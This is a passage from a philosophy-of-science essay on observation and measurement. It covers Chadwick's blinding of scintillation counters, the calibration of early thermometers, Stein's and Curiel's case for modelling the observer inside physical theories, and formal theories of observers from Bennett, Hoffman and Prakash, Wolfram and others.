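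Experts disagree about what went wrong. Chadwick thought the women were entirely honest and saw what they expected to see. Bogen and Woodward emphasise the limits of eyesight, because the Cambridge group found that even trained observers could not reliably tell a proton's flash from an alpha particle's. But that confusion alone would not explain why the women counted flashes when the alpha particles were off.

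Chadwick could discredit the data without knowing which explanation was right or asking whether anyone can see a proton. He used blinding, which keeps observers from knowing which condition they are in. If their counts still change with the condition, the information must be reaching them through the experiment. If the counts stop changing, the information was probably reaching them some other way.

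Blinding also shows why repeatable results are not enough. The Vienna group got consistent counts with its own procedure. Hughes describes Chadwick as imposing Cambridge's procedure on a laboratory with different rules, which raises the question of why Vienna should have accepted it. One answer is that neither laboratory expected protons from carbon when no alpha particles were hitting it, so flashes reported in that condition were false by Vienna's standards too.

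Bogen and Woodward take the case as evidence that observational errors are too varied for any general account to be illuminating. An anatomist who mistakes a stain for part of a nerve cell has a different problem from a counter who sees imaginary flashes, and needs a different remedy. This is plausible, but Chadwick's remedy required him to suspect that what the observers knew could affect what they reported. Even someone concerned only with data needs at least a rough idea of how the observer helps to produce them.

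### Experience as a process without an end-point

John Norton includes the observer without giving observation a special place. In *The Terminal Obsession* (2025) he describes experience as a continuous physical process that connects the thing under study to a record of it. For example, when Krakatoa erupted in 1883, the sound spread outwards and was detected in many places. Anyone who doubted a report from one place could ask whether people nearer the volcano had heard the sound at the right, earlier time. In principle there is always a nearer place, so no single stage of the process is the point at which experience meets the world.

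Norton thinks empiricists went wrong by looking for such a point, usually in a human mind. In 2015, the two LIGO detectors recorded matching signals from a gravitational wave. Physicists established the match by statistical analysis rather than by looking at graphs, and put the probability of noise producing so strong a signal during the search at less than two in a million. When a person does make the observation, investigators can use psychology and physiology to trace the process beyond the person's report and correct that report.

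Astronomers learned to measure and correct for differences between observers. In the late eighteenth century, Britain's Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed his assistant, David Kinnebrook, whose times for stars crossing a line in the telescope were 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than Maskelyne's own. Friedrich Bessel realised in the 1820s that careful observers differ in this way through no fault of their own. At first astronomers could measure only the difference between two observers. In 1887 William Christie described a machine with artificial stars that crossed the line at known times, which let astronomers measure each observer's error. Photographic plates later made the correction unnecessary.

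Norton uses the same idea to answer worries about theory-ladenness. If a description of an observation favours one of the theories in dispute, scientists can "wind back" to an earlier stage of the process and describe that in terms both sides accept. In the 1920s Dayton Miller announced that he had detected the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Supporters of Einstein's theory of relativity, which ruled out such an effect, could restate his result as a shift in a pattern of light and dark bands that depended on the time of day. Both sides agreed that a real shift would count against Einstein. Einstein suspected that uneven temperatures in the apparatus had caused the shift, and either side could investigate that too.

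Norton accepts that missing records may sometimes make winding back impossible. A more basic difficulty is that often the only way to find the value of a quantity is to use the instrument whose reliability is in doubt. Christie, by contrast, could correct an astronomer's timing because he knew independently when his artificial star had crossed the line.

### How to calibrate the first thermometer

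If the thermometer in the lead experiment always read 2 degrees too high, the mean would also be 2 degrees too high, whether it came from five readings or five thousand. The standard error would be misleadingly small. Someone has to calibrate the thermometer, and calibration is the hardest problem for the data-first view.

Nobody can directly perceive the numerical value of a quantity *X* such as temperature. Scientists infer it from something visible, *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury, using a law of the form *X* = *f*(*Y*). Testing this law by experiment requires knowing both *X* and *Y*, but the only way to get *X* is to use the law. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). It is a version of the coordination problem in philosophy. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of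 the same name, gives a historical example. Makers marked thermometers at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into equal degrees. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50 °C, an alcohol one reads 44 °C and a water one reads 26 °C.

Even the boiling point of water was hard to establish, and scientists had to learn how to produce a fixed point before they could use one. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out of it. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, reports that the water then reached 112.2 °C under normal pressure before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually found that steam at standard pressure was more reliable than boiling water.

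De Luc also tested which liquid made the best thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at 0 °C and 100 °C should mix to give 50 °C, and he calculated other temperatures the same way. Mercury came closest to the calculated values. In a mixture that should have been at 40 °C, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 °C, an alcohol one 33.7 °C and a water one 19.2 °C. But De Luc assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton pointed out that nobody had established this, and it is hard to see how anyone could have done so without a thermometer they already trusted.

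In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault asked for less. He did not try to prove that any thermometer gave the true temperature. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed when he varied the glass:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal (°C) | Mercury in ordinary glass (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
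| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other up to 340 °C. He used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to find the temperature of the small amount of air in the connecting tubes. Chang defends this, though it looks like cheating, on the grounds that any resulting error would have been tiny and the test depended only on whether the final readings agreed.

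Regnault's reasoning relied on what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property cannot have two values in the same situation. If two mercury thermometers in one bath give different temperatures, at least one must be wrong. But two thermometers can agree and both be wrong. Thermometers of each type could also agree among themselves but disagree with those of other types, and then the test would not settle which type to use.

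The test also does not determine the scale. Suppose that all air thermometers give the same reading, *T*, and that each reading is relabeled as *T*²/100. The fixed points remain at 0 and 100, and the thermometers still agree, but 50 degrees becomes 25. Agreement between instruments cannot show which of these scales has equal degrees, so scientists needed a theory of what temperature is to choose between them.

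### Whether mutual correction escapes the circle

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance. He and James Joule then tested by experiment how closely real gases followed this definition. The Victorian paper *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* credits them with establishing that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with Thomson's scale. Scientists had therefore used imperfect thermometers to help develop a theory, which they then used to judge and correct the thermometers.

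Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast summarises it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of inquiry to correct that position. In 1837, for example, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C, using an electrical thermometer he had compared with an air thermometer. Six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree, according to NYU's notes. Pouillet had no independent proof that any of the instruments was right at such low temperatures, but gas, alcohol and electric currents respond to cold in different ways, so it would be surprising if they were all wrong by the same amount.

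Eran Tal, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Measurement in Science*, describes calibration as a kind of modelling. He says a measurement consists of a physical process and a simplified model of that process, which people use to work out a value from the instrument's reading. The same reading can therefore lead to different results under different models. In the case of the cup of hot water, only a model that includes the heat absorbed by the thermometer gives the water's original temperature. Calibrating the thermometer means building and testing such a model, which may involve much more than comparing the thermometer with a better one.

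Tal's account helps explain how scientists can judge accuracy without knowing the true value. The definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom at absolute zero, and no real clock contains one. Physicists calculate how heat, magnetic fields and gravity affect each clock, correct for these effects and estimate the remaining uncertainty. If the clocks then agree within their uncertainties, and the uncertainties come from sound models, physicists have good reason to call the clocks accurate. If the clocks disagree by more than this, one of the models may be wrong or the clocks may be measuring slightly different quantities, and the readings alone do not determine which.

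So mutual correction escapes the circle in the sense that it can fail. Regnault's air thermometers might have disagreed as badly as the mercury ones did. But it is not proof, because instruments and models that support one another may share an error that nobody has thought of. The best protection is to use instruments that work on different principles, as Pouillet did, and to keep extending the range of conditions. Success can strengthen the system by providing new checks. Thermometers were first used to measure lead's melting point, which can now help to check thermometers. According to *The Freezing Points of High Purity Metals as Precision Temperature Standards*, the freezing point of one very pure sample of lead varied by only about 0.0001 °C over 30 freezes.

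This depends on having something stable to return to. Votsis, in *Making Contact with Observations*, quotes Woodward's description of phenomena as "relatively stable and general features of the world". In thermometry, the target could change as long as other people could recreate the conditions. De Luc's water behaved differently once he had shaken the air out, but others could prepare water in the same way and check what he had found. Katz could not recreate the conditions with a single nerve, which deteriorated while he was working on it, and nor can a psychologist whose subjects remember the previous test. If two tests of the same person disagree, one may be inaccurate, they may measure different things (a problem of construct validity), or the first test may have changed the person.

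In that last case the principle of single value no longer helps. Chang admits that neither logic nor experience can justify the principle, although he thinks people cannot accept as real anything that violates it. The principle applies only to a single situation, and it leaves open whether the instrument is part of that situation. If it is, two instruments that disagree were never in the same situation and could both be correct; otherwise, at least one is wrong.

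## The view that each theory must include a model of its observer

Howard Stein argued that a physical theory must be able to supply a description that contains both the measuring instrument and its target. Scientists need such a description to work out whether the instrument is part of the situation it measures. *The Measurement Problem Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (Cuffaro, 2023) quotes a 1994 paper in which Stein called the main difficulty "how to get the laboratory inside the theory". Stein thought that without a systematic link to experience, people could understand a theory only as mathematics, not as physics.

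Carnap had hoped to use logic to connect a theory to a separate language of observation. In *Was Carnap Entirely Wrong, After All?* (1992), Stein replied that this does not work, because he could think of no case in which a physicist can "honestly deduce what might honestly be called an observation". He did not think theory-ladenness was the reason, since ordinary people have a good command of the theories behind ordinary reports.

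In his example, an astronomer represents the planets as particles, puts an observer at some latitude and longitude on the Earth, and calculates the angles between the lines from that point to the planets. This predicts where the observer will see them, but it leaves out the light, the air that bends it, the telescope, the eye and the brain. Astronomers include the light and the air in serious work. Including everything else would be intolerably complicated, and nobody knows enough to do it completely.

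An astronomer can schematise the observer as just a point with lines running out of it. Adding this point to a diagram of the solar system is enough to predict what someone will see. Curiel adopted the idea and gave four reasons why physics needs it.

### Correcting a star's position

The simplest reason is the need to correct distortions such as stellar aberration, the shift in a star's apparent position that comes from the telescope's own motion. Suppose that starlight comes straight down on a telescope 1 metre long while the Earth carries the telescope sideways at 29.8 kilometres per second. The light takes about 3.3 billionths of a second to travel down the tube, and in that time the tube moves about 0.1 millimetres. To keep the light in the middle of the tube, the astronomer must tilt it slightly forwards, and the star then appears to lie in that direction. For a star at right angles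 to the Earth's motion, the tilt is the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light:

29.8 / 299,792 ≈ 0.0001 radian, or about 20.5 arcseconds

(An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.) Six months later the Earth is moving the other way, and the star appears shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction. James Bradley discovered aberration in the 1720s while looking for parallax, a different shift caused by the Earth's changing position. Even the nearest star's parallax is less than a twentieth as large as the shift from aberration.

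The length of the tube cancels out of the calculation, so the model needs only a moving line of sight, without lenses, mirrors or an eye. The Earth's rotation adds as much as 0.3 arcseconds at the equator and less elsewhere, so a model precise to that level must also include the observer's latitude.

### Knowing how much error to expect

Measurements never agree perfectly with predictions, and a theory's equations do not show how much disagreement is acceptable. Take a 1-kilogram weight bouncing on a spring with a stiffness of 5 newtons per metre. Newton's mechanics gives the time for one bounce as

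2π × √(1/5) ≈ 2.81 seconds

Suppose a student measures 2.90 seconds. If the student used a stopwatch and could easily be 0.2 seconds out, the result agrees with the theory. If the student used a light beam that times the weight to a thousandth of a second, something is wrong, perhaps because the formula ignores the spring's mass. The equation is the same in both cases, so judging whether the result agrees with the theory also requires a description of the timing apparatus.

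Curiel finds the same reasoning in Newton's *Principia*. Telescopes of different sizes gave different apparent diameters for Jupiter, which affected how far its moons seemed to be from its centre. Newton explained why these measurements would vary before he used the moons' orbits as evidence for his theory. Thermometers need similar attention, because a bulb of gas and an electrical thermometer exchange heat with a fluid in different ways and are affected differently by currents in it.

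### Hertz's search for radio waves

Scientists also need to represent instruments in order to invent them. In the 1880s physicists could derive waves from James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, but nobody knew how to produce or detect them. Heinrich Hertz had to solve both problems together. According to Curiel, Hertz had little idea for most of the search what apparatus would produce the waves, and even less idea what would detect them, so he alternated between building equipment and working out what the equations implied for it.

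Hertz produced electromagnetic waves with two conductors separated by a small gap. Sparks across the gap made electric charge surge back and forth, and fainter sparks in a broken loop of wire some distance away showed that the waves had arrived. In his calculations, Hertz reduced the pair of conductors to a dipole, a pair of opposite charges oscillating along a short line. The historian Jed Buchwald concluded that Hertz needed only this very abstract picture of his instrument, though Curiel stresses that he did need at least this picture.

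Curiel also draws the bolder conclusion that Maxwell's theory had no substantial content about radiation until physicists knew how to test it. The case supports this less well. Hertz was looking for waves with properties he had worked out from Maxwell's equations. He must therefore already have understood much of what the equations implied, though he lacked a way to find out whether it was true.

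The sociologist Harry Collins has described a circular problem that can undermine searches of this kind. To know whether a detector works, scientists must know whether there is anything for it to detect, and they may have only the detector to go on. Curiel thinks that this mutual dependence is harmless and that science could not progress without it. Hertz, at least, could avoid the problem. He put a large metal sheet in the path of the waves and found that the sparks in his loop grew stronger and weaker at regular distances from the sheet, as they should if waves were reflecting off it. A faulty detector would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

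Curiel argues that a test can be fair even when the theory under test also describes the instrument, using the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors as an example. Their designers needed to know how to measure the stretching of solid bodies and exclude other causes of it, such as passing lorries, but they did not need to assume Einstein's field equation, the part of general relativity that predicts what the waves look like. Physicists used that equation to calculate how the detectors would respond to two merging black holes, then compared the calculated curve with the recorded one. The separation is not perfect, since they also used predicted waves to help pick the signal out of the noise, so they needed the further checks on what remained.

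### Finding where a theory applies

Curiel puts most weight on his last reason, that people cannot discover where a theory stops working by studying its equations alone. The Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as air and water, treat a fluid as continuous, so they have solutions at any scale. But real fluids consist of molecules, and quantities such as pressure and temperature stop being well defined at scales a few orders of magnitude greater than the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. In air, that distance is less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre at sea level and more than 10 centimetres at an altitude of 100 kilometres. The equations can therefore describe air in a drinking straw on the ground but not the air around a small spacecraft at that altitude.

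Close to the limit, different types of thermometer give markedly different readings in the same fluid, depending on their shape and even on whether molecules can pass through them. By Regnault's reasoning, at least one of them must be wrong. Curiel's explanation is that the fluid has no single temperature at that scale. To locate the limit, physicists have to model how particular instruments behave near it, and the limit can move as the instruments and models improve.

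A theory can also lose accuracy well before its quantities lose their meaning. Curiel therefore distinguishes two ranges. In the wider one, the theory's quantities are well defined and satisfy the relations it assumes, such as velocity being the rate at which position changes. In the narrower one, its predictions are also accurate. Newton's early models of the Moon seem to fall within the wider range but outside the narrower one. He knew that they predicted the Moon's motion badly, but position and velocity still made sense, and he used the models to build better ones.

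Curiel infers from this that nobody can even define a quantity such as temperature without representing an observer. Cuffaro describes one of Curiel's examples, a version of the international temperature scale that relied on the electrical resistance of platinum between 0.01 °C and 630.5 °C. Outside that range, the platinum formula departs from thermodynamic temperature, and scientists have to take other quantities into account. Cuffaro adds that this does not reduce the meaning of "temperature" to a set of procedures.

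But the example may count against the inference. Scientists could tell that the platinum formula went wrong only because they could compare it with another definition, Thomson's, which doesn't refer to any particular thermometer. They needed a model of the instrument to measure temperatures and to know how far to trust the measurements, but it is less clear that they needed one to define temperature.

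### Four conditions for a measurement

Curiel's four conditions on a measurement appear only in the preprint of his paper, because the journal version had no room for them. A simple gas thermometer shows what each one requires in practice. In this thermometer, a drop of mercury closes off a bulb of gas and keeps the pressure constant by sliding along a tube.

An experimenter who lowers the bulb into warm water can stir the water without stirring the gas, so the two systems are distinct. The fixed quantity of the target is the water's temperature, and the measuring quantity that couples to it is the volume of the gas:

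temperature in kelvins = 273.15 × (volume in the water / volume in melting ice)

If the gas fills 100 millilitres in melting ice and 120 millilitres in the water, the water is at about 327.8 K, or 54.6 °C.

The measurement must also be quick compared with changes in the target. Suppose the gas takes 10 seconds to close about two-thirds of any gap between its temperature and the water's. If the water is cooling by 0.01 degrees a second, the reading is about 0.1 degrees too high. If it is cooling by 1 degree a second, the reading is about 10 degrees too high. But an experimenter who knew how fast the gas responds and how fast the water is cooling could correct the reading, so a slow thermometer may still provide a good measurement. This condition therefore seems too strict, though Curiel says he means only "something like" the four conditions he lists.

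The gas thermometer also helps to explain why entropy does not couple to anything and so fails the conditions. Heat flows between the water and the gas until their temperatures match, which is why the volume of the gas can indicate the temperature of the water. No process runs until their entropies match, and a bathtub of water has far more entropy than a cupful at the same temperature. Physicists therefore have to calculate it. If 10 grams of water with a heat capacity of 41.8 J/K warm up from 20 °C to 60 °C, their entropy rises by

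41.8 × ln(333.15 / 293.15) ≈ 5.3 J/K

where ln is the natural logarithm and the temperatures are in kelvins. Metrologists might still call this a measurement, since their official definition asks only that people obtain the value by experiment. Curiel's definition is narrower, but it explains something that theirs does not, namely why laboratories have thermometers and no entropy meters.

The conditions do not mention a human being. Curiel regards the senses as instruments, and often worse ones than those in laboratories, because scientists know the errors of many laboratory instruments in more detail. He imagines teaching someone who has never heard of temperature to put a thermometer into soup, wait a minute and write down the number. That person can produce a correct record but cannot judge whether to trust it. Unless warned, they would have no way of knowing that holding the thermometer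 with hot tongs matters. For Curiel, trust in a measurement comes from understanding how the instrument and the target interact, and someone with poor eyesight can have that understanding.

### Whether the formal models are enough

Many philosophers would keep the instrument out of the theory. On what Curiel calls the standard view, a theory's content lies in its formal models, which are usually solutions to its equations. In van Fraassen's version, a theory succeeds if all observable phenomena fit into one of its models. Physicists also need to know how to build and use telescopes, but this knowledge is about applying the theory, and much of it comes from other theories such as optics.

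The standard view makes it easy to say that Newton's theory of gravity stayed the same while astronomers replaced their telescopes. It also lets philosophers prove results about theories without discussing equipment. Curiel accepts that this is sometimes worth doing, and praises John Earman's study of which physical theories are deterministic.

Curiel's main objection is that nobody knows most of the models. Physicists can solve the equations of fluid flow or general relativity exactly only in very simple cases. A real glass of water has tiny currents, evaporation at the surface, dust, air bubbles and radio waves passing through it, and no known solution describes all of that. Curiel calls it "an act of faith" to say that the theory's content lies in the full set of solutions and that one of them describes the glass of water.

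The mathematics also does not determine which model to use for a given object. Physicists can model the disc of matter around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, as dust, as a fluid or as electrically charged gas. The dust models are not simply fluid models with the pressure removed. Curiel reports that if the matter is uncharged, the choice between dust and fluid makes no difference to someone observing X-rays. He could not find a publication to cite for this, because specialists pass such things on in seminars and conversation.

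Van Fraassen has more recently said that an account of a theory's quantities must explain how they relate to measurement, and that what counts as measuring them depends partly on the theory. Curiel agrees, but argues that no one can give such an account unless the theory's models can represent measurements. A defender of the standard view could reply that the models can represent them, since a telescope is a physical system like any other. If so, the two sides agree that testing a theory requires a model of the instrument, but disagree about whether knowing how to choose and use that model is part of the theory.

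Curiel's position on that narrower point has a drawback, which he accepts. If a theory includes everything scientists know about applying it, the theory changes whenever their instruments improve. He also admits that he has no criterion for deciding whether a piece of knowledge belongs to general relativity or to the theories behind the instruments, which makes it hard to show that the standard view draws the line in the wrong place. His case for modelling the observer does not depend on this argument, because astronomers must correct for aberration whichever view is right.

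### Quantum theory and laboratory skill

Curiel sets quantum mechanics aside, and says that his four conditions describe exactly the kind of measurement that does not raise the quantum measurement problem. Stein thought that nobody knew how to schematise the observer in quantum mechanics. Cuffaro disagrees. He argues, in the spirit of Niels Bohr, that the observer can be represented by the yes-or-no questions that a particular experimental set-up can answer. He holds that quantum theory requires such a representation, whereas in classical physics it is a practical necessity.

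Much of what experimenters know is also missing from any model. Stein suspected that nobody could learn the principles of experiment without handling instruments. In 2017 Curiel watched Shep Doeleman lead observations of Sagittarius A* by telescopes around the world. When an instrument malfunctioned at an observatory 5,000 metres up in Chile, Doeleman advised the staff to take its oscillators down to 1,000 metres for a few hours. He said he had no idea why this worked.

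When Curiel later checked the story, Doeleman explained that it concerned one quartz crystal, which the observatory used to check its atomic clock, and that the benefit of lower altitude was partly speculation. When the crystal and the clock disagreed, Doeleman suspected the crystal because of his experience with atomic clocks, and he confirmed his suspicion by taking a second crystal to Chile. The test with the second crystal is easy to describe, but Doeleman needed experience to guess which part was at fault. Curiel counts such knowledge as part of a theory's content, and concedes that most of it would be difficult or impossible to set out in full.

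### One theory of observation, or one for each science

The four conditions are general, so each science must supply most of the details. Astronomers needed a moving line of sight and Hertz needed a dipole, but neither would help with a thermometer. Stein said in 1992 that he did not know how anyone might construct a general theory of how theories apply to experience. *An Examination of Some Aspects of Howard Stein’s Work* (Mitsch, 2019) traces this caution through his career. It quotes his remark that no attempt to define empirically legitimate procedures "systematically and globally" had really succeeded, and that scientists had managed without such a definition.

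This view is therefore better described as a demand on each science than as a theory of observation. Philosophers working on it also tend to treat each science separately. For example, the programme of Utrecht University's one-day June workshop, *Schematizing the Observer* (2026), included separate talks on observers in general relativity and in quantum theory.

Physics can meet this demand more easily than most sciences. The gas thermometer works because a known law connects volume to temperature. A psychologist has no comparable law connecting the answers on a questionnaire to a person's anxiety, and the questionnaire may itself make the person anxious. Stein's argument implies that a theory of anxiety should cover that effect too, but it doesn't show how to find a law connecting answers to anxiety.

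Even in physics, a schematic observer may leave out something essential. A line of sight, for example, has a direction but cannot store what anyone learns by looking along it. *The View from Within* (2026) points out that a theory may specify which physical states are possible and how they change without explaining how any of them could serve as a record for an observer inside the world it describes. The paper treats the observer as a physical system whose records are physical states, and asks what such an observer could and could not learn. An answer would apply to every such observer, whatever instrument it used, and so would be more general than anything Stein or Curiel set out to provide.

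## Attempts at a general theory of observers, and limits on self-observation

A few researchers have tried to state what all observers have in common, from thermostats to astronomers. Elshatlawy, Rickles and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers*, write that no single formalism covers the different ways researchers use the word "observer". Quantum physicists often mean a measuring apparatus, cognitive scientists mean an agent that perceives, and computer scientists mean a routine that collects data. Curiel avoids this problem by modelling the observer separately in each theory. A general theory has to find something that all these observers share and that is informative enough to be useful.

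### Observers that draw conclusions

The most precise definition of an observer comes from *Observer Mechanics* (1989), a book by Bruce Bennett, Donald Hoffman and Chetan Prakash. They wanted one mathematical structure for abilities as different as judging depth with two eyes and locating a sound. They argued that all such abilities involve reaching conclusions that the evidence does not guarantee. Hanson's flipping cube, a drawing usually called the Necker cube, is a simple case. Infinitely many three-dimensional figures would look like this drawing from the right angle, but most people see only two, both cubes, one at a time.

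The book's second chapter, *Definition of Observer*, defines an observer as a collection of six things. Prakash (2001), in *A Primer on Observer Theory*, shows what each of them is for the Necker cube:

| Part | What it is | For the Necker cube |
|---|---|---|
| *X*, configuration space | Everything that might be there, in the terms relevant to this observer | Three-dimensional line figures with eight corners |
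| *Y*, premise space | Everything the observer might receive | Flat line figures |
| *E*, distinguished configurations | The members of *X* that the observer is disposed to report | Cubes |
| *S*, distinguished premises | The members of *Y* that something in *E* would produce | Flat projections of cubes |
| π, perspective | The rule that turns each configuration into a premise | Dropping the depth coordinate |
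| η, conclusion kernel | For each premise in *S*, probabilities for the members of *E* that could have produced it | For example, one half for each of the two cubes |

The observer receives only a premise and has to guess the configuration. If the premise lies in *S*, the observer's conclusion is a set of probabilities; otherwise, the observer draws no conclusion. For a person who saw one of the two cubes 90% of the time, η would give that cube 0.9 and the other 0.1.

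Such an observer makes a mistake when something outside *E* produces a premise in *S*. The authors call this a false target. The Necker drawing is one, since it is only ink on flat paper. They call an observer "ideal" if

μ(π⁻¹(*S*) − *E*) = 0

The expression in brackets stands for all the false targets. The measure μ gives how much configuration space they take up, regardless of how often each occurs in the world.

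In *Unity of perception*, Bennett, Hoffman and Prakash (1991) describe a film of a black globe spinning in the dark with small lights stuck to it. A viewer of the film sees dots moving on a rotating sphere. Their theorem says that if three points seen in three frames are rotating rigidly about a fixed axis, the frames almost always fit exactly two such rotations. If the points are moving at random, the frames almost never fit any. An observer that reports a rotation whenever the frames fit one is therefore ideal, in the sense that it will hardly ever mistake random motion for rotation. But it will be wrong every time the film is played, because the dots on the screen all lie in one plane, so an ideal observer can still be unreliable where such films are common.

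Bennett and his co-authors used the definition mainly to restate existing theories of perception in a common form, including theories of stereo vision, moving outlines and sentence parsing. They also used it to criticise regularisation, a popular family of methods that make a problem with many solutions yield only one. A regularised model of vision gives a single precise answer however blurred the image is. If human vision worked this way, blurring a picture might change what people saw but would not make their answers more variable, a prediction the chapter calls "clearly false". Observer theory represents a blurred image as a probability distribution over premises, so the conclusion can become less certain too.

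They also applied the definition to theory-ladenness. Paul Churchland had argued that people can make the Necker cube flip by changing their assumptions, which suggests that beliefs affect perception. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that people cannot choose which two cubes they flip between. In the theory's terms, a person who makes the cube flip is choosing among the conclusions that η allows, while Fodor wanted evidence that beliefs can change η itself. They sided with Fodor on this point and proposed that a group of observers is theory-neutral if it contains no loops, meaning that no observer's conclusions feed back, directly or through other observers, into its own premises. They left open whether human perception contains any theory-neutral groups.

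### Whether the definition could be wrong

The theory's main empirical claim is that every perceptual capacity can be described as an observer. Bennett and colleagues compare this with Church's thesis, which holds that a simple abstract computer called a Turing machine can carry out every computation. Nobody can prove either claim, but a single counterexample would refute it. Bennett and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that their account of rotating dots is relevant to human vision, but these support that account more than the general claim.

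Jepson and Feldman, in *A Biased View of Perceivers*, agree that observer theory belongs in any rigorous mathematics of perception, but deny that it is enough, because an observer applies a fixed theory of its surroundings, while people also choose between theories, revise them and learn new ones, sometimes from a single example. For example, someone who sees a fly turn sharply in mid-air can guess that flies turn like this in many places and at many times.

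A defender could treat the whole perceptual system, with all the input it has ever received, as one enormous observer. Jepson and Feldman call this the "homunculus observer" and accept that it would fit the definition. But it could not learn, because its probabilities would range over an infinite set of possible scenes and a lifetime of data would hardly constrain them. To generalise from a few examples, a perceiver needs a built-in preference for some theories over others. Jepson and Feldman suggest that people might start with a few categories, such as moving smoothly, staying at rest and stopping, and build their theories from those.

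The homunculus observer also makes the general claim look less testable than its authors thought. If an entire perceptual system can fit the definition, it is hard to imagine a capacity that would not. The authors had compared their framework to the formal theory of languages, which lets researchers ask precisely which languages humans speak but doesn't answer the question. The objection does not undermine this more modest use of the framework.

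Later parts of the theory deal with accuracy. In the chapter *Reflexive Frameworks*, the things an observer perceives are themselves observers with the same *X*, *Y*, *E* and *S*. Prakash describes how such observers might interact at random and settle into a stable long-run pattern. An observer perceives truly if its probabilities match that pattern. For example, if one of two cubes were the source of a certain drawing 70% of the time, true perception would give that cube a probability of 0.7. This standard is clear, but applying it requires knowing the 70% independently of the observer, which is the calibration problem again.

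### Observers that discard detail

Stephen Wolfram's *Observer Theory* (2023) starts from the fact that an observer takes in far more detail than it keeps. Many different states of the world lead to the same state of the observer, and Wolfram calls this "equivalencing". For example, gas molecules can strike a piston in countless patterns, but the piston moves as one solid object because the forces holding it together are much stronger than the individual impacts. Its movement indicates the pressure of the gas and almost nothing else about the molecules.

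For example, suppose a box contains four molecules, each in either the left or the right half. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. An instrument that shows only the number of molecules on the left has five possible readings, and six of the arrangements give the reading 2. Wolfram adds that an observer must not merge too many states, since a gauge that always gave the same reading would be useless. He also says that an observer must do some processing of its own.

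He applies the idea well beyond instruments, to language and mathematics. A word such as "rock" merges many different objects, and mathematicians usually work with theorems without tracing every step back to the axioms. His largest claims are about physics. He thinks the universe is part of the "ruliad", his name for the combined result of all possible computations. He argues that the core of general relativity, quantum mechanics and the second law of thermodynamics follows from the structure of the ruliad and two features of human observers, their limited computing power and their belief that they persist through time.

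Physicists knew all three theories long before Wolfram derived them, so deriving them is a weak test of his own theory. He has not derived the Standard Model of particle physics, and suspects that some of its details reflect features of observers that nobody has yet identified. That makes his theory hard to refute, because someone can always propose another feature when it fails to yield a known law. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar complaint about Wolfram's wider physics project in Scientific American in 2020, before *Observer Theory* appeared.

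In Wolfram's picture, a quantum computer follows many threads of history at once, and an observer has to merge them to get a single answer. He suspects that the merging will tend to take at least as much effort as the parallel work saves. Standard quantum theory instead predicts large net savings on some problems, such as factoring big numbers, so a large enough quantum computer could show that he is wrong.

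Wolfram admits that his account is partly circular. Picking out an observer in the ruliad means finding a pattern that persists, but whether two successive patterns count as the same depends on which differences an observer ignores. He thinks further assumptions, for instance about the size of observers, could remove the circularity. He also says a general theory still needs a more formal definition.

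Even with such a definition, merging states would not explain why anyone should trust a reading. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees too high merges the same states of the water as an accurate one. The two differ in what people conclude from the reading. *Observer Mechanics* represents this conclusion with η, and Wolfram's theory has no equivalent.

### Feedback and translation

Elshatlawy and colleagues, two of whom work at organisations that Wolfram founded, define a minimal observer as a system with inputs, internal states, outputs and a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. One rule determines its next state from its present state and input, and another determines its output from its state. The output must also affect the surroundings in a way that changes later inputs. A thermostat qualifies because it detects cold, switches on the heater and then detects the warmer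 air. An electron does not qualify because it has no internal mechanism that updates its state in response to measured inputs.

The last requirement, called feedback closure, gives odd results in science. A photographic plate in a telescope records a star without affecting it, so the plate is not an observer on this definition. A thermometer that cools the water it measures comes closer to qualifying because of that effect, which experimenters try to remove. The paper also presents record-keeping as the feature that observers in different fields share, but leaves memory out of its minimal definition. Record-keeping is probably the better criterion for science, since an astronomer can use a photograph that had no effect on the sky.

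Dodig-Crnkovic (2025), in *Observers as Agents*, uses "observer" more broadly still. Observers are agents embedded in the world, and any system may observe and be observed at the same time. The examples range from quantum systems and bacteria to legal systems and forests. Bacteria, for instance, release signalling molecules and change their behaviour when the local concentration passes a threshold. On this view, objectivity means that observers with different perspectives can translate their reports into one another's terms and find that the reports agree.

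Relativity provides an excellent example of such a translation. Suppose that one observer finds two flashes of light to be 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart. A second observer, moving at 60% of the speed of light, is present at both flashes and finds them 4 seconds apart with no distance between them. They disagree about time and about distance, but they get the same value for the time squared minus the distance squared:

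5² − 3² = 4² − 0² = 16

The theory specifies how to convert either report into the other. Ecologists who standardise their methods can also compare reports from different places, but they have no law for converting one observer's report into another's.

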